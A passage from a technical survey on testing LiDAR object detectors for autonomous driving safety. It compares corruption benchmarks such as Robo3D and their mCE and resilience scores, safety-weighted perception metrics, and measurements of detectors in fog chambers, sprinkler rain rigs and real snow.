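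The five grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. That is manageable, but it leaves out combinations across groups, such as a scratched lens in low light. Multiplying the grids to include them all would give about 81 million rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave choosing the most critical combinations to future work.

Full coverage of a grid also proves nothing about factors that aren't in it. None of the 22 factors in the example table is rain, fog or snow. The expert input was only illustrative, so a real team would presumably add weather, but coverage could reach 100% without it. The method deliberately excludes surface reflections that create ghost objects, as well as factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames. A LiDAR developer should include dropped frames, because at 80 km/h each lost scan uses up 2.2 m of the distance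 available for stopping.

Data can reveal conditions that the experts left out. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, used a Bayesian network to study a LiDAR system that detects vehicles. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects that gives each effect a probability for every combination of its causes. Common safety methods have trouble with such combinations because failure mode and effects analysis considers one failure at a time and fault tree analysis assumes that the basic events are independent. Adee's network began with expert knowledge and linked missed vehicles to occlusion, reflections, truncation and weather.

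To see how strongly a condition C is associated with a miss M, Adee uses positive pointwise mutual information. The usual definition is

PPMI = max(0, log₂[P(M, C) / (P(M) × P(C))])

If a detector misses 5% of vehicles overall and 20% in rain, the ratio is 4 and the result is 2. If rain makes no difference, the result is 0. A high value identifies a condition worth investigating, but not necessarily one that accounts for much of the risk, because a very rare condition can score highly and still cause few of the misses.

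Adee then used hypothesis tests to look for scenes that the network didn't explain. The search identified traffic density as a new triggering condition, which Adee added to the network before repeating the analysis. Crowded traffic isn't a corruption, so simulating fog or noise would not have revealed it. People need to check the results of such a search, because testing 100 irrelevant conditions at the 5% level would produce about five false discoveries, and Adee's examples include labelling errors, which can make a correct detection look like a miss. Adee also lists rare events and the supply of labelled data among the thesis's limitations.

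Czarnecki and Kuwajima question whether developers need to identify triggering conditions. A network may miss a car because of its background or a noise pattern that nobody can describe, and proving the cause would require changing only that feature. They propose dividing the expected conditions into classes and measuring the rate of harmful error sequences in each. Catalogues such as the camera HAZOP can guide the division. An unknown cause still contributes to the measured rate, provided it appears in the test data about as often as on the road.

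This reply works well for conditions that are common but hard to describe. It is much weaker for rare ones, which may never appear in the test data. The developer will also find it harder to fix a detector whose failures have no known cause.

Automated search can target rare failures by running the driving software in simulation and changing the inputs until it fails. Some methods look for any failure, others look for the most likely one, and others estimate the probability of failure. They can find combinations that experts might not have tried, such as light fog with a dark car on a bend. However, Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that these searches can require many simulations and, unlike an exhaustive analysis of a model, provide no guarantee. They can also find only failures that the simulator can represent.

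Expert analysis, recorded data and automated search are worth combining because each can find conditions that the others miss. Before adding a new condition to the list, the developer still has to determine its strength, operating situation and permitted error. Conditions that all three methods miss remain part of the residual risk.

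## Benchmarks that average error over simulated corruptions

Once a developer knows which conditions a detector has to handle, they need scans that show those conditions. Robustness benchmarks are an inexpensive source. Researchers take a public dataset recorded in good weather, alter its point clouds with software and keep the original labels. Anyone can then measure how much accuracy a model loses between the clean and altered scans. The benchmarks usually average the results into one number per model, which is much less useful for a SOTIF argument than the individual results.

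### How Robo3D corrupts a scan

*Robo3D* applies eight corruptions at three severity levels to the validation scans of four driving datasets: KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. The corrupted sets add a "C" to the name, as in KITTI-C. Each set contains 24 corrupted versions of every scan, which makes between about 90,000 and 144,000 labelled scans per set. *Robo3D* tests 34 detectors, segmentation networks and variants, using published weights where possible.

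| Corruption | What the simulation does | Settings on KITTI-C, light to heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Weakens each echo with distance, and substitutes a false point where the fog's own echo is stronger | Backscatter coefficient 0.008, 0.05, 0.2 |
| Wet ground | Weakens echoes from the road and deletes those below the noise floor | Water depth 0.2, 1.0, 1.2 mm |
| Snow | Places random flakes in the path of the beams and recalculates the echoes | Snowfall rate 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 mm/h |
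| Motion blur | Adds random noise to the coordinates | Standard deviation 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 m |
| Missing beams | Deletes every point from randomly chosen laser channels | 48, 32, 16 channels |
| Crosstalk | Moves a small random share of the points a long way | 0.6%, 0.8%, 1% of points |
| Incomplete echo | Deletes random points on vehicles and two-wheelers | 75%, 85%, 95% of their points |
| Cross-sensor | Deletes channels, then half of the remaining points | 48, 32, 16 channels |

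The paper describes 48, 32 and 16 as the numbers of channels removed, but they are probably the numbers kept, because otherwise the light level would be the harshest.

Some of these simulations only loosely resemble the conditions they represent. "Missing beams" represents dust and insects on the sensor window, but it deletes whole scan lines, while real dirt blocks a patch. "Motion blur" scatters points at random, while a moving scanner skews them smoothly. "Wet ground" omits spray and mirror images. Measurements in real weather are needed to judge whether the simulated fog and snow are realistic.

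The severity levels have no fixed physical meaning either. Heavy motion blur on KITTI-C is 0.10 m, half the light level on SemanticKITTI-C (0.20 m), even though both datasets come from the same recording car. In the fog simulation, the level sets only the backscatter, and the software draws the extinction coefficient separately from six values between 0 and 0.06 per metre. Visibility is about 3 divided by this coefficient, so every fog level mixes visibilities from 50 m to unlimited. The earlier requirement, fog with visibility down to 180 m at 80 km/h, matches none of the three levels. To test it, a developer would have to fix the extinction coefficient and generate new scans.

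### Corruption error and resilience rate

Robo3D's main score compares a model's errors with those of a baseline model. For corruption i at severity levels l = 1 to 3, the corruption error is

CE_i = Σ_l (1 − Acc_{i,l}) / Σ_l (1 − Acc_{i,l}^baseline)

where Acc is the usual accuracy measure for the task, such as AP for detection on KITTI or mean IoU for segmentation. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the eight corruptions:

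mCE = (CE_1 + … + CE_8) / 8

The baseline is CenterPoint for detectors and MinkUNet for segmentation networks. Scores are percentages, so 100 matches the baseline and a lower score is better. A second score, the resilience rate, ignores the baseline and measures how much of its own clean accuracy a model keeps:

RR_i = Σ_l Acc_{i,l} / (3 × Acc_clean)

Its average over the corruptions is the mean resilience rate (mRR), and a higher value is better.

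In KITTI-C fog, for example, PointPillars has an average AP of 45.70 and CenterPoint 53.10. Their errors are 54.30 and 46.90, which gives PointPillars a corruption error of 115.8. Its clean AP is 66.70, so its resilience rate in fog is 45.70 / 66.70, or 68.5%.

The table shows the AP of four detectors on KITTI-C, averaged over the severity levels.

| Condition | PointPillars | CenterPoint | PV-RCNN | Part-A² (anchor-free) |
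|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.70 | 68.70 | 72.36 | 76.28 |
| Fog | 45.70 | 53.10 | 55.36 | 58.06 |
| Wet ground | 66.71 | 68.71 | 72.89 | 76.29 |
| Snow | 35.77 | 48.56 | 52.12 | 58.17 |
| Motion blur | 47.09 | 47.94 | 54.44 | 55.15 |
| Missing beams | 52.24 | 49.88 | 56.88 | 59.46 |
| Crosstalk | 60.01 | 66.00 | 70.39 | 75.59 |
| Incomplete echo | 54.84 | 58.90 | 63.00 | 65.66 |
| Cross-sensor | 37.50 | 45.12 | 48.01 | 51.22 |
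| **mCE** | 110.7 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| **mRR** | 74.9% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

Snow nearly halves the AP of PointPillars, while wet ground makes no difference to any of the four detectors, because the wet-ground simulation changes only points on the road and the detectors are meant to find objects standing on it. Wet ground still counts for an eighth of the mCE. Part-A² has a corruption error of 75.8 for wet ground only because it is more accurate than CenterPoint on clean scans. The cross-sensor corruption, which counts for another eighth, simulates a change to a LiDAR with fewer channels, which a production vehicle with a fixed sensor will not experience.

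The accuracy of segmentation networks depends more on the type of corruption. On SemanticKITTI-C, KPConv, which works directly on the points, keeps 88% of its accuracy in fog but 41% under motion blur. One version of Cylinder3D, which divides space into cylindrical cells, keeps 61% in fog and 96% under motion blur.

A model's weakness on one dataset can disappear on another. Under crosstalk, GFNet keeps only 27% of its accuracy on SemanticKITTI-C but 87% on nuScenes-C, while the baseline MinkUNet keeps 93% and 35%. The simulated crosstalk moves 3% to 12% of the points in nuScenes-C, compared with at most 1% in SemanticKITTI-C. This could explain MinkUNet's drop, but GFNet did far better under the stronger corruption. A developer therefore can't assume that a robustness result will carry over to a vehicle with a different sensor.

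The scoring rule can also create differences between datasets. Under motion blur, detectors keep 82% to 91% of their score on nuScenes-C but only 70% to 75% on KITTI-C, even though the noise there is much weaker. Robo3D suggests that training on sparse scans may make detectors more tolerant of local noise. Another likely reason is that nuScenes matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres, while KITTI requires the boxes to overlap. Noise of 0.3 m hardly moves the estimated centre of a car, but it can make the box fit poorly.

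### Several benchmarks, one set of names

A benchmark published a year earlier uses the name "mCE" for a different quantity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 corruptions at six severity levels to the 7,481 labelled scenes of KITTI, which gives 1,122,150 examples. The survey *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* by Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) gives the scoring formula as

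CE = OA_clean − OA_corrupted

where OA is overall accuracy. The mCE is the average of this drop over all corruptions and the five severity levels above zero. Level zero is the clean scan, so a sixth of the 1.1 million examples appear to be unaltered copies.

This version of mCE is an absolute drop and uses no baseline. Li and colleagues found an average drop of 11.01% across eight detectors, whereas a typical Robo3D score is around 100. The two definitions can also rank detectors differently. The last column of the next table applies the absolute definition to Robo3D's own KITTI-C results.

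| Detector | mCE relative to CenterPoint | mRR | Average drop in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-A² (anchor-free) | 82.2 | 81.9% | 13.8 |
| PV-RCNN | 90.0 | 81.7% | 13.2 |
| PointRCNN | 91.9 | 83.5% | 11.6 |
| SECOND | 95.9 | 82.9% | 11.7 |
| CenterPoint | 100.0 | 79.7% | 13.9 |
| PointPillars | 110.7 | 74.9% | 16.7 |

Part-A² is the best of these detectors by the first score, but it loses more AP than PointRCNN because its clean AP is six points higher. Accuracy in fog matters more for choosing a detector to use there, while the size of the drop matters more for diagnosing a weakness.

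The choice of corruptions also determines how much each kind of problem counts toward the average. Only three of the 25 corruptions used by Li and colleagues simulate weather. Another five move, rotate, bend, stretch or resize objects, which tests how well the detector handles unfamiliar shapes and poses rather than sensor degradation. Fog therefore counts for 4% of the average, while these five count for 20%.

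Different benchmarks also share dataset names. Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models*, built a second SemanticKITTI-C from the same 4,071 validation scans as Robo3D's. Its 16 settings cover six types of corruption: fog, snowfall, stray points throughout the scene, local distortion, and reduction to 32 or 16 laser channels. The heaviest distortion adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m to a fifth of the points. The lightest motion blur in Robo3D's SemanticKITTI-C has the same standard deviation but affects the whole scan. Song and colleagues describe a benchmark with 27 corruptions and five severity levels that is also called KITTI-C, like one of Robo3D's. Its relative corruption error is the drop in AP divided by the clean AP, so an error of 18% corresponds to a resilience rate of 82%.

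### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Robo3D*'s 2023 tables are now mainly of historical interest. The best published segmentation network in them scored an mCE of 99.2 on SemanticKITTI-C and 92.6 on nuScenes-C. *VaViT* (2026), a segmentation network built around a standard transformer, scores 92.8 and 82.1. These are the lowest scores in its comparison, but the comparison omits a result from *Robo3D* itself, which reached 83.2 on SemanticKITTI-C by retraining MinkUNet with mixed scenes, variable cell sizes and randomly thinned point clouds. Most of the gain came from mixing parts of different scenes, an existing technique that lowered the score from 100 to 86 by itself.

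*VaViT* also shows how little the average reveals about individual conditions. Under motion blur on SemanticKITTI-C, the model keeps only 36.2% of its clean accuracy, a mean IoU of about 24. The Cylinder3D version mentioned above reaches 59 under the same corruption, although its mCE is ten points worse.

*NUC-Net* (2025), which uses cells of varying size, claims the best robustness on SemanticKITTI-C among the methods it compares. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) report 99.5 for FRNet and 105.9 for HARP-NeXt on the same set. They say they retrained every model from scratch, but they probably copied the older models' corruption scores from Robo3D, so those scores do not independently confirm Robo3D's results. The scores match Robo3D's 2023 tables almost everywhere to the first decimal place, and retraining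 normally shifts results by more than that. For example, three training runs of VaViT that differed only in their random seed gave clean scores of 67.6, 67.9 and 68.1.

For detection, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses its own protocol on the KITTI and ONCE datasets. It trains detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans, then tests them on one validation set that mixes six corruption types. AP for cars on corrupted KITTI scans rose from 62.17 to 67.10 for SECOND and from 61.03 to 64.35 for PointRCNN. The average gain over 12 combinations of dataset, detector and class was 4.03 points. For pedestrians on ONCE, however, PointRCNN's AP fell from 4.19 to 3.87. The drop is small, but an AP of about 4 means the detector is practically useless for pedestrians in these scans, and the average gain does not show this.

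Training on corrupted scans also changes what the test measures, because a detector trained on simulated fog may have learned patterns specific to the simulator. *Robo3D* avoids this in its training method by deleting random points instead of using the benchmark's corruptions, on the grounds that the pattern of a real corruption is hard to predict.

### The case for simulated corruptions

Benchmark builders have good reason to simulate corruptions instead of testing in real bad weather. Recording and labelling bad-weather data is expensive, and the resulting datasets are narrow. Li and colleagues point out that Boreas, a dataset collected for its weather, has only four rainy and five snowy scenes, and that another dataset, Seeing Through Fog, divides fog only into "light" and "dense". Some degradations, such as a failing laser channel, would be difficult to collect at all.

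Simulation also allows a fairer comparison. Hahner and colleagues had to compare foggy scenes with different clear ones. In a corruption benchmark, the clean and corrupted versions of a scene have the same cars in the same places, so any difference in score comes from the corruption. Other researchers can download the scans and repeat the test, and a developer can compare a dozen models in the time it takes to organise one test drive.

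These comparisons have exposed specific weaknesses. Yan and colleagues tested 11 segmentation networks and found that networks that project the points onto a flat image suffer badly in simulated fog but tolerate local distortion, while those that work directly on points show the opposite pattern. Robo3D's results broadly agree, although the agreement is weaker than it looks because both benchmarks use the same original scans and fog simulator. The pattern still gives a developer something definite to check. *NUC-Net* reports that making Cylinder3D's cells four times as coarse radially raises its mCE from 103.3 to 115.8, with losses under every corruption. A team that coarsens the grid to save computing time could catch such a loss the same day. Li and colleagues also found that corruptions widely trigger false detections, so a developer who checks only for missed objects would overlook part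 of the problem.

A developer who wants to find weak points can read the error separately for each corruption, such as fog or crosstalk, and does not need the average.

### Two detectors with the same mCE

To illustrate the problem with averaging, suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions and the baseline has an error rate of 0.5 under both.

| | Fog | Crosstalk | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
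| Detector A error | 0.2 | 0.6 | (0.4 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.8 |
| Detector B error | 0.6 | 0.2 | (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8 |
| Share of driving time | 2% | 0.01% | |

By mCE the detectors are equally good. Multiplying each error by the share of driving time gives

A: 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0041

B: 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.0001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0120

B's frequency-weighted error under these corruptions is about three times A's. B could have the lower error if the vehicle drove in a place without fog but with many other LiDARs. The benchmark can't be used to determine which case applies, because the corruption frequencies depend on the ODD.

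Real models differ as much as these invented ones. On SemanticKITTI-C, one version of PIDS, a point-based network, has an mCE of 104.1, and the Cylinder3D version discussed above has 103.1. PIDS has a higher mean IoU than Cylinder3D in fog (48 against 37) but a lower one under motion blur (23 against 59).

Weighting by frequency is an improvement, but it still isn't a risk calculation. If both invented detectors also have an error rate of 0.1 in clear air, which fills the remaining 98% of the time, their total errors are 0.102 and 0.110. This small difference grows if the error is the chance of missing a stationary car in one frame and the vehicle is in danger after 14 misses in 55 frames, as in the case study by Salay and colleagues. With independent misses, that happens in 0.08% of approaches in clear air. In fog, it happens in about 20% of approaches with detector A and nearly all approaches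 with detector B. Over all conditions, a vehicle using B is in danger about four times as often as one using A. The same error rates can therefore make B look equal to A, slightly worse or much worse, and only the last comparison is related to collisions.

### What the score leaves out

Like AP, mean corruption error does not weight objects by importance, and a model with a high segmentation score can still perform poorly on an entire group of road users. Abou Haidar and colleagues merged the detailed labels of SemanticKITTI into seven broad groups, including one for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. On clean scans, FRNet had the highest score of all the models on the detailed labels, at 66.0, but scored only 55.6 on this group. MinkUNet scored 64.3 on the detailed labels and 83.5 on the group. A vehicle developer should almost certainly prefer MinkUNet here, although it ranks lower.

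The score also can't show whether misses are brief or lasting. Testing on consecutive scans would help only if the corruption also persists from scan to scan. Yan and colleagues draw a new fog density for each scan, which could make visibility jump from 50 m to 600 m within a tenth of a second. Choosing missing channels at random causes a similar problem if the software chooses again for every scan. An object missed in one scan may then be detected in the next, whereas dirt on a real sensor window stays in place.

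Robo3D applies one corruption at a time, which its team acknowledges as a limitation. A car in winter may have a salty sensor window, a wet road and snow in the air, and a detector that copes with each separately could fail when all three thin the same part of the point cloud. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) partly addresses this by applying Robo3D's fog, snow and motion blur to the LiDAR and corresponding effects at the same severity level to the cameras. This tests whether a second sensor still helps when the weather affects both, but it doesn't combine several causes. Matching the severity levels is also a convention, since level 2 fog for a camera need not correspond to the same visibility as level 2 fog for a LiDAR.

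Finally, the benchmarks test a model on its own, without the vehicle's brakes, a tracker to bridge short gaps in detection, or a planner to slow the vehicle in fog.

### Weighting errors by their danger

Several metrics try to restore the importance of each object. The simplest approach changes how much each object counts. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) calculates three scores for an object B: one for its distance, one for whether its path leads to a collision, and one for the time until that collision. A weighted sum of the three gives the object's criticality κ(B). Recall then becomes a ratio of criticalities:

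safety-weighted recall = Σ κ(detected objects) / Σ κ(all real objects)

Suppose ten cars surround the vehicle. One is stopped ahead in its lane and has a criticality of 0.9, and the other nine are parked and have a criticality of 0.1 each. A detector that misses one car has an ordinary recall of 90%, whichever car it misses. Its safety-weighted recall is 94% if it misses a parked car and 50% if it misses the stopped one. The method weights precision in the same way, so a false detection in the vehicle's path lowers precision more than one on the pavement.

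Other metrics define importance differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as safety-critical if it is closer than the safe following distance in the RSS rules, so the same missed car can be critical at motorway speed and unimportant in a car park. The metric also considers how long the detector takes to find the object. *EPSM* (2025) adds the likely severity of a collision and combines the assessment of object detection with one of lane detection.

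A second approach measures what an error would make the vehicle do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes two quantities. False Speed Reduction is the total speed that the vehicle loses by reacting to persistent ghost objects. Maximum Deceleration Rate is the hardest braking that a missed object requires. The earlier car, for example, approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and receives its first usable echoes from 31 m. If the detector finds the vehicle at once, stopping requires 3.1 m/s², ignoring the reaction time. After ten missed scans only 17 m remain, and the car needs 5.6 m/s². On a wet road where it can manage only 4 m/s², five missed scans leave too little distance to stop. Unlike AP, Maximum Deceleration Rate is in units that a brake engineer can compare with the braking the vehicle can achieve.

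Metrics can also change what counts as a correct box. The USC metric requires the reported box to cover the real object completely, both from the vehicle's viewpoint and from above. A box that places a car 1 m too far away fails because the nearest metre of the car is outside it, whereas a box that is slightly too large can pass. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checked USC against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated vehicle acts on the detections and the scene responds. Any safety metric needs this kind of validation, since otherwise its weights are only opinions about what matters. The paper also discusses planner-centred metrics, which compare the paths the planning software produces from the detected objects with those it produces from the real ones. These metrics capture relevance most directly, but their scores depend on a particular planner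 and can change after a software update.

A developer could calculate any of these metrics separately for each corruption, but the result would not be a rate of harm. The calculation would also need recordings that include speeds and consecutive labelled frames, which KITTI's detection set lacks.

### A noise limit for each driving scenario

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), by two NVIDIA researchers, proposes replacing the single score with two limits per driving scenario. It tests Alpamayo R1, a model that takes camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation of it. All the corruptions affect the images, so the numbers can't be used for LiDAR, but the format of two limits per scenario could be.

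One benchmark uses 1,996 driving clips under eight conditions: four strengths of random pixel noise, two levels of fog, darkening and brightening. Its first limit is the strongest noise σ at which the average error of the planned path stays within 15% of its value on the uncorrupted clips. For all clips together, this limit is σ = 50.

The second limit concerns severe errors. The corruption changed the model's explanation in 5,443 of the 15,968 tests, and in those tests the path moved much further from the clean one. The researchers sorted these changes into six bands by size and classed the top two, with average displacements of 76 m and 124 m, as severe. The displacement is summed over the whole planned path, and the researchers call it a proxy because they had no collision data.

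| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit σ | Severe share when the explanation changed | Severe share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Right turn | 40 | 70 | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 13.6% | 5.3% |

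By the first limit, the model tolerates more noise when responding to stop signals than when keeping its lane, but its stop-signal failures are four times as likely to be severe. An average over scenarios would hide both differences. A red light remains visible through a lot of noise, but a model that misreads it drives on when it should stop, whereas poor lane keeping usually produces a small drift.

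The last column, which is not in the paper, is the severe share multiplied by the fraction of tests in which the explanation changed. It is slightly higher for intersections than for stop signals. A cap on severe errors should use this figure, because the published share doesn't account for how often the model fails. The column still omits any severe errors that occurred without a change of explanation.

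The noise limits are less certain than the severe shares. Resampling the clips gave 95% intervals of 10 to 70 for lane keeping and 50 to 70 for stop signals. The 15% rule also allows more added error in scenarios where the model is already less accurate. The model's clean error is 1.31 m for lane keeping and 2.47 m at stop signals, so the rule allows an extra 0.20 m and 0.37 m respectively. A fixed limit in metres, based on lane width or distance to the stop line, would be easier to defend.

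Priyadershi and Frtunikj present the two limits as an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, and a scenario passes only if it meets both. They don't set the permitted share of severe errors, and they say that deriving it from a target level of risk is outside the paper's scope. Without that derivation, the limits can't serve as an acceptance criterion. For a LiDAR detector, the first limit could be a minimum visibility or a maximum blocked angle for each scenario and speed, and the second could be the cap on lasting misses described earlier.

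## Measurements in real and artificial rain, fog and snow

A simulated corruption supports a safety argument only if the detector fails in it much as it would in real weather. Researchers can check this in controlled conditions, using chambers and sprinklers, or by recording real weather on winter roads. So far, the simulated and real failures match poorly. The measurements also show that labels such as "heavy rain" or "light snow" poorly predict the points that reach the detector.

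### Fog chambers

A fog chamber is a hall that nozzles fill with water droplets, usually around a fixed scene of cars, mannequins and road signs. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) used the chamber of the French research centre Cerema, which can hold fog at a chosen visibility with either small or large droplets. An instrument called a transmissometer measures the share T of light that crosses a known distance L. Visibility V then follows from the extinction formula given earlier:

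V ≈ 3L / (−ln T)

If 74% of the light crosses 10 m, for example, visibility is about 100 m.

Some experimenters record continuously as the fog thins, which covers many densities in one run. In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), visibility began at 10 m and rose past 300 m. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) covered visibilities from 10 to 100 m three times and also recorded rain at 15, 33 and 55 mm/h. The number of points scattered by the weather correlated with the visibility or the rain rate, which supports Molloy and McDermid's idea of using backscatter to recognise bad weather. The correlation would probably be weaker on the road, where the background keeps changing.

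Chambers are also short. Mohamed and Huang mention a fog model designed to reproduce measurements from a 30 m chamber, while the car in the earlier example needs 58 m to stop from 80 km/h. An experimenter can partly compensate with thicker fog. Fog with 93 m visibility removes the same share of an echo from 30 m as fog with 180 m visibility removes of one from 58 m. However, a car at 30 m returns nearly four times as many points as one at 58 m, and the thicker fog scatters about twice as much light back. The extra points make the car easier to detect, but the extra scatter makes false points worse, so a result at 30 m can't simply stand in for one at 58 m.

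### Rain rigs

Rain is harder to imitate than fog. In the 200 m chamber used for *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of LiDAR sensors, rain fell on only half the track, and the sensors detected "rain pillars", probably where the water fell most densely beneath the nozzles. A detector might report such a pillar as an object, and the developer would learn nothing about natural rain from that error.

Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE-3D*, used sprinklers on an outdoor track at CARISSMA, a German test centre. They recorded stationary cars, cyclists and pedestrians by day and night at nominal rates of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h. They write that the average rates match the nominal ones, but a calibration of the track by the ROADVIEW project found less rain, especially at the higher settings. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, report its measurements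 for CARISSMA and for Cerema's chamber:

| Facility | Nominal rain rate (mm/h) | Measured mean (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| Cerema | 17 | 19 |
| Cerema | 50 | 39 |
| Cerema | 101 | 83 |
| Cerema | 175 | 139 |

The rain is also uneven. At the 10 mm/h setting on the CARISSMA track, the rate varied between 8 and 14 mm/h over the first 80 m and fell below 2 mm/h beyond that, partly because of wind. The 50 mm/h field is at most 28 m long. A beam aimed at a car 58 m away would cross 28 m of rain at about 31 mm/h and 30 m of dry air, an average of 15 mm/h. A test report that gave the rate as 50 mm/h would overstate that average more than threefold.

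Measured losses vary accordingly across the four rain-rig experiments on LiDAR that Xia and colleagues compare. In two of them, at up to 50 mm/h and at 55 mm/h, both the number of points on the target and the strength of the echoes fell. In a third, at 20 to 40 mm/h, the echoes weakened but the number of points hardly changed. This can happen because a sensor keeps reporting a point until its echo drops below the detection threshold. In the fourth, at 20 to 120 mm/h, the number of points fell at medium and high rates, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters had changed the nozzles between settings, which also changed the size and spread of the drops.

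Drop size matters because a rain rate measures falling water, whereas the loss of light depends on the total cross-section of the drops in the beam. If all drops have diameter D and fall at speed v, a rain rate R gives an extinction coefficient of roughly

a ≈ 3R / (D × v)

Small drops have more cross-section for the same amount of water, and slow drops spend longer in the beam, so rain with the same gauge reading can weaken the beam by different amounts. At 10 mm/h, 1 mm drops falling at 4 m/s give an extinction coefficient of about 0.002 per metre, or a visibility of 1.4 km. At the same rate, 0.5 mm drops falling at 2 m/s give 0.008 per metre, or 360 m.

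### Equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues propose a way to work out which natural rain a rig setting corresponds to along the sensor's path. They set a rig to "drizzle" and measured the rain at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. At each point, a laser instrument called a disdrometer counted the drops by diameter and fall speed. The researchers compared these counts with natural rain of a similar rate, using more than 10,000 one-minute samples from a year of measurements in Zhengzhou, China. The comparison gives each point i a realism score w_i, which is higher the closer the drops are to natural ones. The equivalent rain rate of a path is the average of the local rates R_i, weighted by realism:

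R_eq = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i

If one point has 8 mm/h with a realism of 0.6 and another has 16 mm/h with a realism of 0.2, the equivalent rate is 10 mm/h, compared with a plain average of 12 mm/h.

The six paths run lengthwise through the rig, all under the same "drizzle" setting. Path VI lies between IV and V, and its values are interpolated.

| Path | Mean rain rate (mm/h) | Equivalent rain rate (mm/h) | Realism of the path |
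|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

Moving the sensor and target sideways by less than 2.4 m can therefore more than double the equivalent rain rate. The wettest paths are also the least realistic. The rig produced more small, slow drops than natural rain does.

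The equivalent rate doesn't fully correct for such drops because it is a weighted average of the measured rates. If the drops were equally unrealistic along the whole path, the weights would cancel out and the equivalent rate would equal the plain mean, even if the rain blocked four times as much light as natural rain does.

Xia and colleagues deal with this partly by reporting realism separately and partly by checking the LiDAR's response. They placed a dummy 20 m from the sensor and compared the number and brightness of its points with recordings of an identical set-up in natural rain. Paths IV and VI came closest to the natural recordings. On paths II and III, the values were near or below the bottom of the natural range, as an excess of small drops would cause. They widen the uncertainty of any path whose response falls outside the natural range and recommend paths IV and VI.

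This is a clear improvement on quoting the rig's setting. Nobody ran a detector, however, so it is less certain that one would perform equally well in 11.5 mm/h of natural rain and on Path IV. The researchers recognise that the LiDAR's response can't confirm the method, because it is already included in the uncertainty. They tested one setting of one rig, and their natural samples stop at 20 mm/h, below many of the rates that test facilities use.

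### Simulated rain and sprinkler rain

Raisuddin and colleagues also compared sprinkler rain with simulated rain. They applied a physical rain model to their dry recordings at the same nominal rain rates, then tested how well software could identify the points caused by raindrops. The scores are IoU percentages.

| Nominal rain rate | Statistical filter, simulated | Statistical filter, sprinklers | Trained network, simulated | Trained network, sprinklers |
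|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 55 | 16 | 99.99 | 97 |
| 25 mm/h | 69 | 29 | 99.99 | 94 |
| 50 mm/h | 78 | 19 | 99.99 | 95 |

The filter, which removes isolated points, works better in heavier rain in simulation, but under the sprinklers it performs much worse and shows no such trend. The network's near-perfect score suggests that it learned the simulator's own pattern, which is also the researchers' explanation. Some of the network's drop in performance under the sprinklers could come from the labels, because an automatic procedure labeled every point above the road and outside the marked objects as rain.

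The comparison covers rain points in static scenes and does not measure missed cars. It includes no natural rain, so the paper's claim that sprinklers resemble natural rain more than the simulation does is plausible but untested.

### Detection that improved in heavier snow

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five detectors on road data from snowy drives. Surprisingly, car detection became more accurate as the snow intensity rose.

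The study uses two datasets. WADS-3D, from northern Michigan, has 30,104 labelled cars in 4,100 frames, made by rotating 2,050 full scans. CADC, from Canada, has 7,000 frames from a LiDAR with 32 channels instead of 64. For the WADS-3D tests, the researchers trained the detectors (SECOND, Voxel R-CNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A²) only on clear-weather scans from KITTI. For CADC, they trained the detectors further on half the frames, with the snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in.

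"Snow intensity" in this study is the number of isolated, dim points that two filters pick out in the forward view, not a snowfall rate. It ranges from 764 to 19,386 per frame in WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 in CADC. The researchers sorted the frames by this number into bins with similar numbers of cars, then calculated AP for each bin. In WADS-3D, AP rose with snow intensity for every detector. In CADC it rose less steadily. The detectors missed fewer cars, while the number of false detections fluctuated.

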